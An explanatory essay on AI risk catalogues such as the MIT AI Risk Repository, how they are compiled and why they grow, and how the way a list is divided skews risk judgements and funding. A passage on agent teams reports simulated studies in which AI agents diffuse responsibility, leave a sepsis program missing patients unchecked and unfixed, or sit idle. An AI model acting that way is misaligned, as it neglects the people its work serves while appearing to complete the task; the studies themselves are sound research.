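# How expanding lists of AI risks shape or distort research prioritization

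## Risk catalogues and the problem of choosing what to study

A risk catalogue is a published collection of risks, usually sorted into categories. Researchers, companies and government bodies have written dozens of them for artificial intelligence, most since 2020, and a few now compile the others. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these compilations, a database of 1,725 entries from 74 earlier documents. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland keeps it up to date.

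Suppose a foundation wants to plan its grants from that database and can pay for perhaps thirty projects over the next few years. Even if every project addresses a different entry, more than 98% of the entries will get no funding. At two minutes an entry, one person could read the whole list in about a week and a half, but would still have no ranking, because Slattery and colleagues could not record how likely each risk is, how bad it would be, or how it interacts with the others. Anyone else with a fixed budget has the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that NIST, the US standards institute, already tells organizations in its risk framework to triage because resources are finite, and that there have been few systematic attempts to rank AI risks by priority.

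People who build and use risk catalogues disagree about whether a longer list leads to better choices about what to study. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing terms that sound alike in meaning but differ, and a single example helps to distinguish them.

### One risk, taken apart

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on web pages containing people's names, email addresses and medical details. The chatbot sometimes reproduces some of this information when strangers ask certain questions.

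A hazard is a possible source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, takes this definition from safety engineering and uses a separate term, "hazardous event", for the occurrence that can cause the harm. Here the personal details stored in the model are the hazard, and the reply that gives them out is the hazardous event. The harm is what happens to the person afterwards, such as someone opening a bank account in her name or her employer learning of an illness. A model can hold the details for years without harming anybody. Usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review for governments, counts events themselves as hazards, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that people writing about AI often use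 "hazard", "risk" and the security term "threat" interchangeably.

The word "risk" causes more confusion. Safety engineers use it to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as do Bengio and colleagues. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes at least four meanings people have given the word. For the chatbot, the risk could be the unwanted event (it gives out an address), its cause (nobody cleaned the training data), its probability (say, one conversation in ten thousand), or its expected cost, which is probability multiplied by consequence. If a leak costs its victim $2,000 on average, the expected cost is 20 cents a conversation.

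The MIT repository defines risk more loosely, as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, a definition Slattery and colleagues adapted from the Society for Risk Analysis. An entry can meet this definition without including estimates of probability and severity, which an engineer would expect.

Likelihood is how probable the harm is within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be if it happened. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 broad AI risks, using a five-year period and a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). One leaked address would be at the bottom of that scale, while a leak of a whole country's health records might be a good deal higher.

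The rate at which a model fails a test can be mistaken for the likelihood of harm. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) follows one risk, the leak of personal data, through an audit, using published test results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers put an email address into the model's context and then tried to extract it. The model disclosed the address in 0% of trials when it had no example of a leak to imitate, 51% after one example, and 84% after three. These rates show how easily someone who tries can get the address from the model. The likelihood of harm also depends on how many people try and what they do with the addresses they get.

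In the same audit, Galdon Clavell and colleagues convert each disclosure rate into a grade from 0 to 5 and call it "severity", although it mostly records how often the model fails. The thresholds do reflect some judgement about how bad a disclosure is. The worst grade starts at a 60% rate when the model repeats something a user typed in, and at 30% when it repeats something from its training data, because in that case the user doesn't know the exposure is happening.

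A harm is plausible if a credible causal path leads to it, which can be judged without first estimating a numerical probability. For the chatbot, the tests establish most of this path because they show private details passing from the model's context to its output. The remaining step, from disclosed details to fraud or embarrassment, is an ordinary one.

Tractability is how much a given amount of extra work would reduce a risk or settle a question about it. A model's leaks of personal information would be tractable if three engineers could largely stop them by spending six months stripping most identifying details from the training data. The problem would be less tractable if outsiders could still identify people from the details that remained, such as a job title combined with a home town and a rare disease.

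### What counts as one entry

A risk entry is one item in a catalogue, whatever its breadth. The MIT total of 1,725 entries includes broad categories such as "Privacy risks" and narrow ones about leaking sensitive information, so a risk and one part of it can be counted separately. Granularity, or how finely a list divides its subject, can vary widely even within one catalogue.

The MIT scheme places the leak in one of its 24 subdomains, compromised privacy. The Eticas taxonomy lists it as one risk, with the ways it can come about underneath. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), which presents IBM's catalogue, spreads the same danger over at least eight entries: personal information in data, personal information in prompt, exposing personal information, reidentification, prompt priming, and three kinds of attack (membership inference, attribute inference and extraction).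 Two of the eight are hard to tell apart, since the description of an extraction attack repeats that of an attribute inference attack almost word for word.

A list can follow a stated rule for dividing risks, even though no division is simply correct. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split an entry when assessing it would take two different test methods, and merge two entries when auditors would always test them together. This gives them 70 entries in 10 categories. The rule suits auditors, who organize their work by test, but research funders organize theirs by project, and one project on why models memorize their training data could help address several of IBM's eight entries.

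### Causes, harms, missing safeguards and trends

Entries differ in kind as well as in breadth. Some name a cause of harm, some name the harm itself, some name a precaution that somebody failed to take, and a few name a society-wide change. The table gives one example of each kind from the IBM catalogue and one from the MIT subdomains.

| Kind of entry | Bagehorn and colleagues (IBM) | Slattery and colleagues (MIT) |
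|---|---|---|
| Cause | Personal information in data | Competitive dynamics |
| Harm | Exposing personal information | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Missing safeguard | Lack of testing diversity | Governance failure |
| Social trend | Impact on jobs | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |

Even this sorting takes some judgement. Exposing personal information is a hazardous event by the definitions above, though many people would say the exposure wrongs the person whether or not anyone uses the information for fraud.

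The mixture makes entries hard to compare. Personal information in the data can lead to personal information in the output, and a developer who cleans the data has dealt with much of both, so a list that scores them separately counts part of the danger twice. "Lack of testing diversity" harms nobody by itself, so its severity depends entirely on which faults testers miss. The likelihood of "impact on jobs" is undefined until someone says how large an impact they mean, because some loss of work to automation is close to certain and a collapse of employment is not.

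Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave competition between AI developers the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, as the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. But the text they read described competition as developers rushing out unsafe systems, and the harm those systems cause is mostly covered by other entries on the same list.

Entries also differ in whose risk they describe. The IBM catalogue includes "data usage restrictions", meaning laws that limit what a developer may do with data, and "data privacy rights alignment", the concern that a request to delete someone's data could force a company to retrain its model at great expense. These laws protect people, such as someone whose medical details a chatbot gave out, but they appear as risks because IBM wrote its catalogue for organizations that deploy AI.

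Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider it pervasive for risk lists to mix different kinds of entries, such as "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". They object that an auditor has to know what to measure, where to look for it and what to recommend, and a flat list does not separate the three. A funder has a similar problem, because research on causes, harms and safeguards calls for different people and produces different results.

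### Largest, first to fix, first to study

"Which risks should have priority?" can mean which risks are largest, which to mitigate first, or which to research first. The answers can differ, but readers of a catalogue can easily confuse the questions because it offers one list for all three. Slattery and colleagues distinguish them, listing ranking the risks, ranking the proposed controls, and attending to underexplored areas as separate tasks that remain to be done.

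Spending on mitigation in proportion to expected harm works well if a dollar buys about the same proportional reduction in every risk, but often it does not. This approach is nonetheless common advice. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 has organizations rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then allocate spending this way. Suppose that leaks of personal data from a chatbot cost its users $10 million a year in expectation, and that a $1 million filter would halve the loss. Bad medical advice from the same chatbot costs $100 million a year, and the best known remedy, also costing $1 million, would reduce that by 1%. The filter comes first, even though medical advice is by far the larger risk, because the filter saves $5 million a year and the medical remedy saves $1 million.

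Research may call for the opposite order. The filter already works and needs engineers to install it. The risk from medical advice has no good remedy, so a study with a fair chance of finding one could be worth far more than another study of leaks. It could also be worth nothing if the answer would come too late or nobody would act on it. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. This value can be high even for a risk that may turn out to be small, provided that the findings could change the decision.

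Expert surveys do not easily separate these questions. The 272 experts rated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition among developers fell from about 17% in the first scenario to 7% in the second, but Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot show whether such drops occur because a risk is tractable or just because its estimate started high.

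Gaps in coverage also need careful interpretation. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the documents they reviewed covered risks from many AI systems interacting, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. They suggest that such gaps can guide research. But these percentages measure how often catalogues list a topic, which is different from how much research exists on it. A topic may also be missing because everyone overlooked it or because most authors considered it and thought it minor, and the count doesn't show which.

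### The arguments over long lists

Supporters of long lists worry most about what a short one leaves out. When the MIT repository first appeared, Peter Slattery said in VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* that, until then, researchers could either spend a lot of time going through a scattered literature or rely on a few existing frameworks that "might miss relevant risks". The frameworks his team reviewed covered on average 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains. Omissions from a short list are hard to notice because nothing in the list marks what is missing.

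Risk catalogues sometimes omit risks deliberately. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It explains the change and mentions a United Nations panel whose work includes the wider concerns. Still, a foundation that planned its grants from the 2026 edition alone might overlook privacy risks, such as chatbots that leak personal information.

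The other argument for risk catalogues is that they give researchers a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues observe that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, so two laboratories could both report progress on privacy and have no findings in common. Bagehorn and colleagues likewise wanted IBM's catalogue to provide a shared vocabulary and to help identify research opportunities on neglected risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* offers the repository as a "common frame of reference" that can help in developing research. A catalogue can serve these purposes without anyone working through every entry.

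Critics answer that people feel they should address every entry in a list of dangers, rather than consult it like a dictionary, and that a team that tries to cover them all will examine none thoroughly. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, whose firm audits AI systems, say that the MIT repository's hundreds of entries "overwhelm scoping", the stage at which an audit team decides what to examine. Their own audits typically cover ten to thirty entries, and they wanted a structure that a team could keep in mind as a whole. Coverage was never their main aim, and gaps are less of a problem for an auditor with a client and a deadline than for a field trying to anticipate new dangers.

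The other charge is that a list makes unequal risks look equal. The risks in the MIT repository run, by its own description, "from plagiarism to pandemics", and each occupies one row. IBM's catalogue uses the same template for students who plagiarize with AI as for people who use it with the sole intention of harming others. The template has fields for a description, a concern, a type and a tag, but none for how bad or how likely the harm is. Careful readers know that a shared format does not mean equal weight, but the two camps tend to make different assumptions about whether busy readers keep that in mind.

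The MIT team always planned to rank the risks after listing them, and told VentureBeat that the next phase would show which ones most concern experts. In that phase, Saeri and colleagues asked about the 24 subdomains instead of the 1,725 entries. A chatbot's leak of private information therefore shares a single score with the loss of trade secrets and with systems that infer private facts nobody disclosed. A foundation that trusted that score would still have to decide which of these risks to study.

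## How AI risk catalogues are built and why they grow

All 1,725 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository come from other people's lists. Slattery and colleagues compiled them through a systematic review, in which researchers set their search terms and selection rules in advance and then apply them to whatever the search returns. They did not set out to identify new risks or to test whether the listed ones were real. The review method explains much of why the repository is so large and keeps growing.

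### From 17,288 records to 74 documents

In April 2024 the team registered its protocol and searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, along with seven preprint servers. It looked for English-language work that combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Together with a citation search and suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records.

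Two reviewers screened the records with ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, having screened 7,945 and left the other 9,343 unread. The first ranking put one of four papers the team already knew to be essential several thousand places down. A second ranking method showed it to them within two records, and they continued until that method had also produced 50 irrelevant records in a row. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

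To be included in the repository, a document had to propose its own structured classification of AI risks and cover more than one sector. The team rejected documents about a single kind of risk, industry or product, which makes sense for a review of classifications. But under these rules a short paper that sorts forty risks under new headings can add forty entries, while a careful study showing that one risk is serious adds none.

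### From documents to rows

Five researchers copied the categories and subcategories from each document, keeping the original wording to avoid imposing their own interpretation. As a result, when two documents describe the same risk in different words, the risk gets two rows.

The team then sorted the rows in two ways. For each, it took an existing scheme, tried it on a sample of entries, changed it where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the scheme was stable. The causal scheme, which started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The documents attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. Intended and unintended outcomes each accounted for 35%.

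The domain scheme started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. That taxonomy had six areas, and the team added a seventh for failures of AI systems themselves because so many entries fit none of the six. The table shows the result.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
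| Privacy and security | Compromised privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
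| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

One person coded each entry and put it in the single most relevant subdomain, taking hard cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the repository's entries into the seven domains, and the results matched those of Slattery's team for 83% of entries. Many of the disagreements concerned entries that fit two domains equally well, such as one about AI-generated content that spreads falsehoods, discriminates and leaks private data.

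The coders set aside 87 entries that did not fit the definition of a risk. One of these read "Governance - Regulation" and did not explain how regulation was a danger. Another 136 lacked the detail needed for causal coding. In the domain scheme, 219 entries, or about one in eight, have no subdomain. All of these entries are still included in the total of 1,725.

### What the total measures

The first public version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents, or about 18 per document. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 documents with about 300 entries in December 2024, nine with about 600 in April 2025, and nine with about 200 in December 2025. These rounded figures add up to somewhat more than the total of 1,725, although the update lists no removals. The documents added in April 2025 averaged about 67 entries each, three times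 as many as those added in December 2025. This difference reflects how finely each document divides its subject.

People recommended 122 documents to the repository, through a public form or in contact with the team. The 31 that met the criteria are the only documents added since the first version. The later growth therefore depends on who writes lists of risks, and on who knows about the repository and suggests one. One document added in December 2025 was a British government discussion paper from 2023, so its risks had been in print since before the repository existed. The total would also stay the same if developers eliminated one of the listed risks.

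### Rarely listed risks: the case of agent teams

The share of mentions each risk receives is also hard to use as a measure of danger, partly because counting by entries and counting by documents give different rankings. Toxic content accounts for more entries than unfair discrimination (8% against 6%) but appears in fewer documents (33% against 63%). Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, account for more entries than competition between developers (3% against 1%) but appear in far fewer documents (7% against 21%).

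The 7% comes from five documents, all added in the last two updates. None of the 56 documents in the first two versions has an entry in that subdomain. One of the five, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, covers no other subdomain, so a strict reading of the rule against documents on a single kind of risk might have excluded it.

Experiments from late 2026 suggest that such a low count can be a poor guide. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model, with one as project manager and eight as coders. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but no program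 could do both on these data.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, and only 1 and 5 points with the two least capable models. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with each team member leaving problems to the others. Teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it was missing patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The pattern was weaker on a second job, building a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation. On that job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less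 of the difference between teams and single agents.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people. In one of its four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

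Both studies used simulations, so they don't measure how much harm agent teams do in real hospitals or companies, and the sepsis study tested only Anthropic's models. Some of the failures were easy to fix. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent without those instructions. Still, the studies found a large, measurable risk in current models that most lists leave out.

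Slattery and colleagues had already suggested that multi-agent risks deserved more attention because AI systems increasingly act on their own and interact with one another. They knew this from following the technology. The count alone gives no reason to prioritize multi-agent risks over AI welfare, which appears even less often.

### Why entries pile up

People can add entries to a catalogue by copying them from a published list, but to merge two entries someone has to decide that both mean the same thing, and software is only a limited help. Rao and colleagues, who compiled a catalogue from developers' documents, first used programs to match entries by wording and meaning, but a check showed that this was only "partially effective". The first author then went through every subcategory by hand and a second author verified each deletion, which shrank the list by a further fifth, from 3,588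 entries to 2,863.

Different names for one risk make merging harder. Bagehorn and colleagues show that IBM's page on hallucination, meaning false output from a model, links to two related risks in other catalogues. NIST's "confabulation" means much the same thing, while "overreliance", from a list by the software-security organization OWASP, concerns users who trust the output too much. Merging all three would lose the distinction between a model's error and a person's.

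For their entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups, Galdon Clavell and colleagues found ten counterparts in eight other frameworks but judged none an exact match. Their entry on leaks of personal data had four exact matches. The MIT repository has no such links between its rows. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the repository comes as spreadsheets, whereas IBM and Eticas publish their catalogues in formats designed for software to read and connect.

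The repository has no field for likelihood or severity, so an editor could not easily drop an entry for being trivial either. Slattery and colleagues describe in detail how they add new documents twice a year, but they give no rule for retiring entries. Such a rule is possible, since Galdon Clavell and colleagues have retired 33 concepts from the Eticas vocabulary, including 25 of the narrowest kind, and keep the old identifiers working as redirects. But Eticas owns its vocabulary and can change it at will. The MIT team set out to record what other people had written, and deleting entries that now look redundant would make that record less accurate.

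Language models might make the lists grow faster, since they can produce any number of plausible-sounding risks. Rao and colleagues describe several tools that use them to help developers think of risks. These include AHA!, which describes possible harms using either a language model or paid volunteers online, and CardGen, which fills in missing parts of a model's documentation, including the section on risks. A generated risk could then enter a published list and later a catalogue, though there is no good evidence on how often this happens. The MIT team says it extracts details such as the author, year, wording and page number for each entry, but does not mention recording whether a language model suggested the risk.

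### Developers, researchers and the news

Copying is much better documented. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Nearly 53,000 kept the site's template, which asks the developer to fill in the risks. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards. GPT-4o extracted 3,588 risks from these cards, which the researchers later cut to 2,863. On a sample of 50 cards, its extractions agreed with human annotation 90% of the time.

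They also ran the same procedure on cards from October 2022. Between the two dates, the number of cards rose about fourteenfold, and the number of distinct risks, before the final merging, rose from 474 to 3,588. The share of cards with any section on risks fell from 17% to 14%, so the list grew because developers were publishing many more models.

Rao and colleagues then compared the risks that developers and researchers emphasize with harms that had already happened. They used all 37,401 mentions of risk in the cards, including copies, to represent developers, and the 967 entries in the version of the MIT repository they downloaded to represent researchers. The harms came from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. GPT-4o classified each incident into one of the seven MIT domains three times, and an answer counted only if it came up at least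 twice. The contrasts are clearest in four domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and failures of the system itself (37%, compared with 24%). Developers can see these problems while testing a model, whereas fraud usually becomes visible only after other people have access to the model.

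None of the three columns measures how dangerous anything is. The developers' figures give extra weight to the cards that other people copied most. The incident figures depend on what journalists report, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that slow, diffuse harms such as growing inequality seldom make the news. They defend the researchers' interest in such harms as forward-looking. A catalogue built only from incidents would mostly miss these harms.

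Rao and colleagues also conclude that developers and researchers both give too little attention to malicious use. This conclusion fits the developers better, because the researchers' share, 17%, is not far below the 22% among incidents. The gap is clearer for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of incidents but only 5% of entries in the current version of the MIT repository. Before moving any grants, a funder would still want to know how much money the victims lost and whether research or policing would do more to prevent such losses.

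### What a comprehensive list is good for

Common terms are the most plausible of the benefits that Slattery and colleagues expect from their repository, because a shared set of 24 subdomains is useful regardless of how many entries each one contains.

The repository doesn't contain enough information to reveal gaps or guide research. Slattery and colleagues point out that only 13% of its risks are coded as arising before deployment, and worry that people may overlook threats from the development of AI itself. But they add that the right proportion depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which their review could not establish. The figure also depends on how authors describe each risk. For example, biased training data exists before deployment, while the unfair decision it leads to comes after, and the coder records whichever one the author presented as the risk.

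Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that the repository's comprehensiveness "limits operational use". They object to the number of entries, the mixture of causes and harms, and the separate entries for equivalent ideas from different sources. In a review of other lists, they consider this duplication "the cost of comprehensiveness" rather than a flaw. Eticas, the firm behind the argument, sells audits and was presenting its own taxonomy, so it has an interest in making these criticisms. But the point about duplicates is sound, because they follow directly from the decision to copy each author's wording.

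The criticism applies to the 1,725 rows much more than to the 24 subdomains, which are fewer than the 70 entries in Eticas's own taxonomy. The subdomains have the opposite problem of being too broad. "Lack of capability or robustness" includes a medical system that cannot weigh fairness between patients, a model confused by unusual input, and an ordinary software bug, and nobody could design one study to cover all three.

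People who want to use the repository therefore tend to build something in between. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, the head of AI at Credo AI, which makes AI governance software, says the repository gave his firm "a structured starting point" for its own framework. That framework has a little over 80 risk scenarios. The company had to decide which of the repository's more than 1,600 entries to combine, which to leave out and how to separate the rest.

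## How the division of a list changes what people judge important

Anyone who turns the MIT repository's 1,725 entries into a usable list has to decide where one risk ends and the next begins. Experiments since the 1970s show that these divisions change how likely people think each danger is and how much money they give it, even when they have the same information. None of the experiments used AI risks, but the tasks resembled what a funder does with a risk catalogue.

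### The car that fails to start

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to work out how a system can fail. The failure goes at the top, and the branches below it group the possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start. It had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. Some college students saw the full tree, while others saw one of two versions with three branches removed. All participants read that the branches shown probably did not cover every possibility, so a careful reader of a shorter tree would have counted delays from the missing branches under "all other problems".

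The same three psychologists give the average answers in a later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The last row of the table shows what students would have given "all other problems" if they had allowed for the missing branches.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
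| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Expected for "all other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The three branches missing from the first short tree had accounted for 39% of delays in the full one. Without them, "all other problems" rose by only 6 percentage points, and the remaining 33 went to the branches still on the page. A second study found the same pattern, and also that people who saw a short tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. By analogy, a short catalogue of AI risks could shift concern toward the risks it lists and make AI look safer overall.

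Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did somewhat better than students. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the first short one. The second group gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but should have given it 44.1% to be consistent with the first group. About two fifths of the omitted branches' weight had moved to "all other problems", compared with one sixth for students. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh given these figures, though the groups were small.

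In the 1978 experiments, people also judged a subject more important when its branch was split into two. Adding detail under the branches had only small effects. If this carries over to risk catalogues, the number of headings a subject gets should influence its perceived importance more than the number of examples under each heading does.

### Why unlisted causes lose weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate "all other problems": availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and a list does not bring to mind the causes it omits. Ambiguity arises because a fault such as a corroded cable could fit more than one branch, so people may count it under whichever one they see. Credibility is the assumption that whoever drew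 the tree included the causes that matter. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was and, separately, observed people as they came up with causes.

The third explanation makes the behaviour look fairly sensible. Someone who knows little about engines has reason to trust a diagram by someone who knows more. A newcomer to AI safety might likewise assume that a domain with six subdomains is more important than one with two. This would be a mistake with the MIT taxonomy, because the team divided the domains to fit the entries it had collected and did not estimate their importance.

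Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account. In their theory, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, and two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. They call this evidence "support". The judged probability of one possibility, A, against the alternative, B, is

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

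The way a question divides a list of harms can change a reader's estimate for one of them, even if she learns nothing new about it. Suppose she has 2 units of support for "AI-enabled fraud will be the costliest AI harm this year" and 8 for "some other AI harm will be". Her estimate for fraud is 2/10, or 20%. If the question lists voice-cloning scams, fake investment sites and forged documents, it may remind her of cases she had forgotten and raise the support for fraud to 3. Her estimate becomes 3/11, or 27%. If the question lists the other harms instead, and their support rises from 8 to 12, her estimate for fraud falls to 2/14, or 14%.

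Tversky and Koehler found that spelling out a possibility raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternative lowers it. They also found that when people judge several parts separately, the total tends to exceed their estimate for the whole, and that this excess is greater for probabilities than for frequencies. Participants in the car experiments estimated frequencies, so the results may understate the effect on a survey in which people estimate probabilities.

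The theory implies that a person's probability estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Their objection concerns questions with two possible answers and leaves the effect of spelling out a danger largely intact.

### The pull toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, identified a further cause. They propose that people start by giving every category they see the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. As a result, their answers depend on how someone has divided the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a model that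 combines the two influences. In a simple form, it is

judged share = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × believed share

Here n is the number of categories on the list, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. At w = 0 people report exactly what they believe, and at w = 1 they ignore their beliefs and divide everything equally. If a subject takes up k categories, its equal share is k/n instead of 1/n.

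The MIT taxonomy divides AI risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Weighting each domain equally gives AI system safety 14% of the total, but weighting each subdomain equally gives it 25%, because it contains 6 of the 24. Misinformation, which contains 2, falls from 14% to 8%.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide, and its staff believe each of these domains deserves 20%. The amounts below assume w is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

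| Domain | Staff divide money over 7 domains | Staff divide money over 24 subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety | $1.71 million | $2.25 million |
| Misinformation | $1.71 million | $1.42 million |

On the longer list, safety research receives over $800,000 more than misinformation research, although the staff think the two deserve the same amount. The foundation could check whether the choice of list affects the allocation by asking one group of staff to divide the money using the shorter list and another group using the longer one.

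However, the pull toward equal shares can't fully explain the car experiments. The missing branches and "all other problems" made up 4 of 7 categories on the full tree and 1 of 4 on a short one. Even if the students had given every category an equal share (w = 1), the combined share of these categories would have fallen by only 32 percentage points, from 57% to 25%. The students' figures fell by 33 and 38 points, so some of the drop must have had another cause, such as failing to think of the missing causes. Conversely, Fox and Clemen found that availability, ambiguity and a wish to please the experimenter could not fully explain partition dependence in their own studies.

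### Dividing money

Partition dependence also affects how people divide money. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students how a university should divide its financial aid among families in six income brackets. One group saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one above that. The other group saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. Although the researchers told the students that the brackets were arbitrary, the first group gave 95.9% of the money to families earning $75,000 or less, while the second group gave them only 47.7%.

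Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University. They expected a weaker effect because the campus had recently argued about financial aid and many people there had strong opinions on it. The results were almost the same, at 94.7% and 49.4%. People who received financial aid were just as susceptible.

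The researchers then showed 98 other people both sets of brackets side by side. The last digit of each person's student number determined which set they used, so everyone could see that the choice was arbitrary. The gap remained, at 93.0% and 51.7%. Warning readers of a risk catalogue not to treat its categories as equal would therefore probably not help much.

The formula does not fit these figures exactly. To produce the gap between 94.7% and 49.4%, w would have to be 0.68, and participants would have to believe that poorer families deserved 119% of the money. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the bias better than its exact size.

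In another experiment from the 2005 paper, people divided a hypothetical donation between one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund received 21% on average when all five funds appeared as separate options, and 55% when the local funds appeared under a single "local" heading. A funder who lists four kinds of misuse beside a single heading for failures of AI systems could shift money toward misuse in the same way.

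Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly succeeded, often with smaller effects. *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated three of the 2005 studies with 607 Americans recruited online. In the financial aid study, the difference between the groups fell from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.1, which is still very large. In another study, it fell from 1.3 to 0.4.

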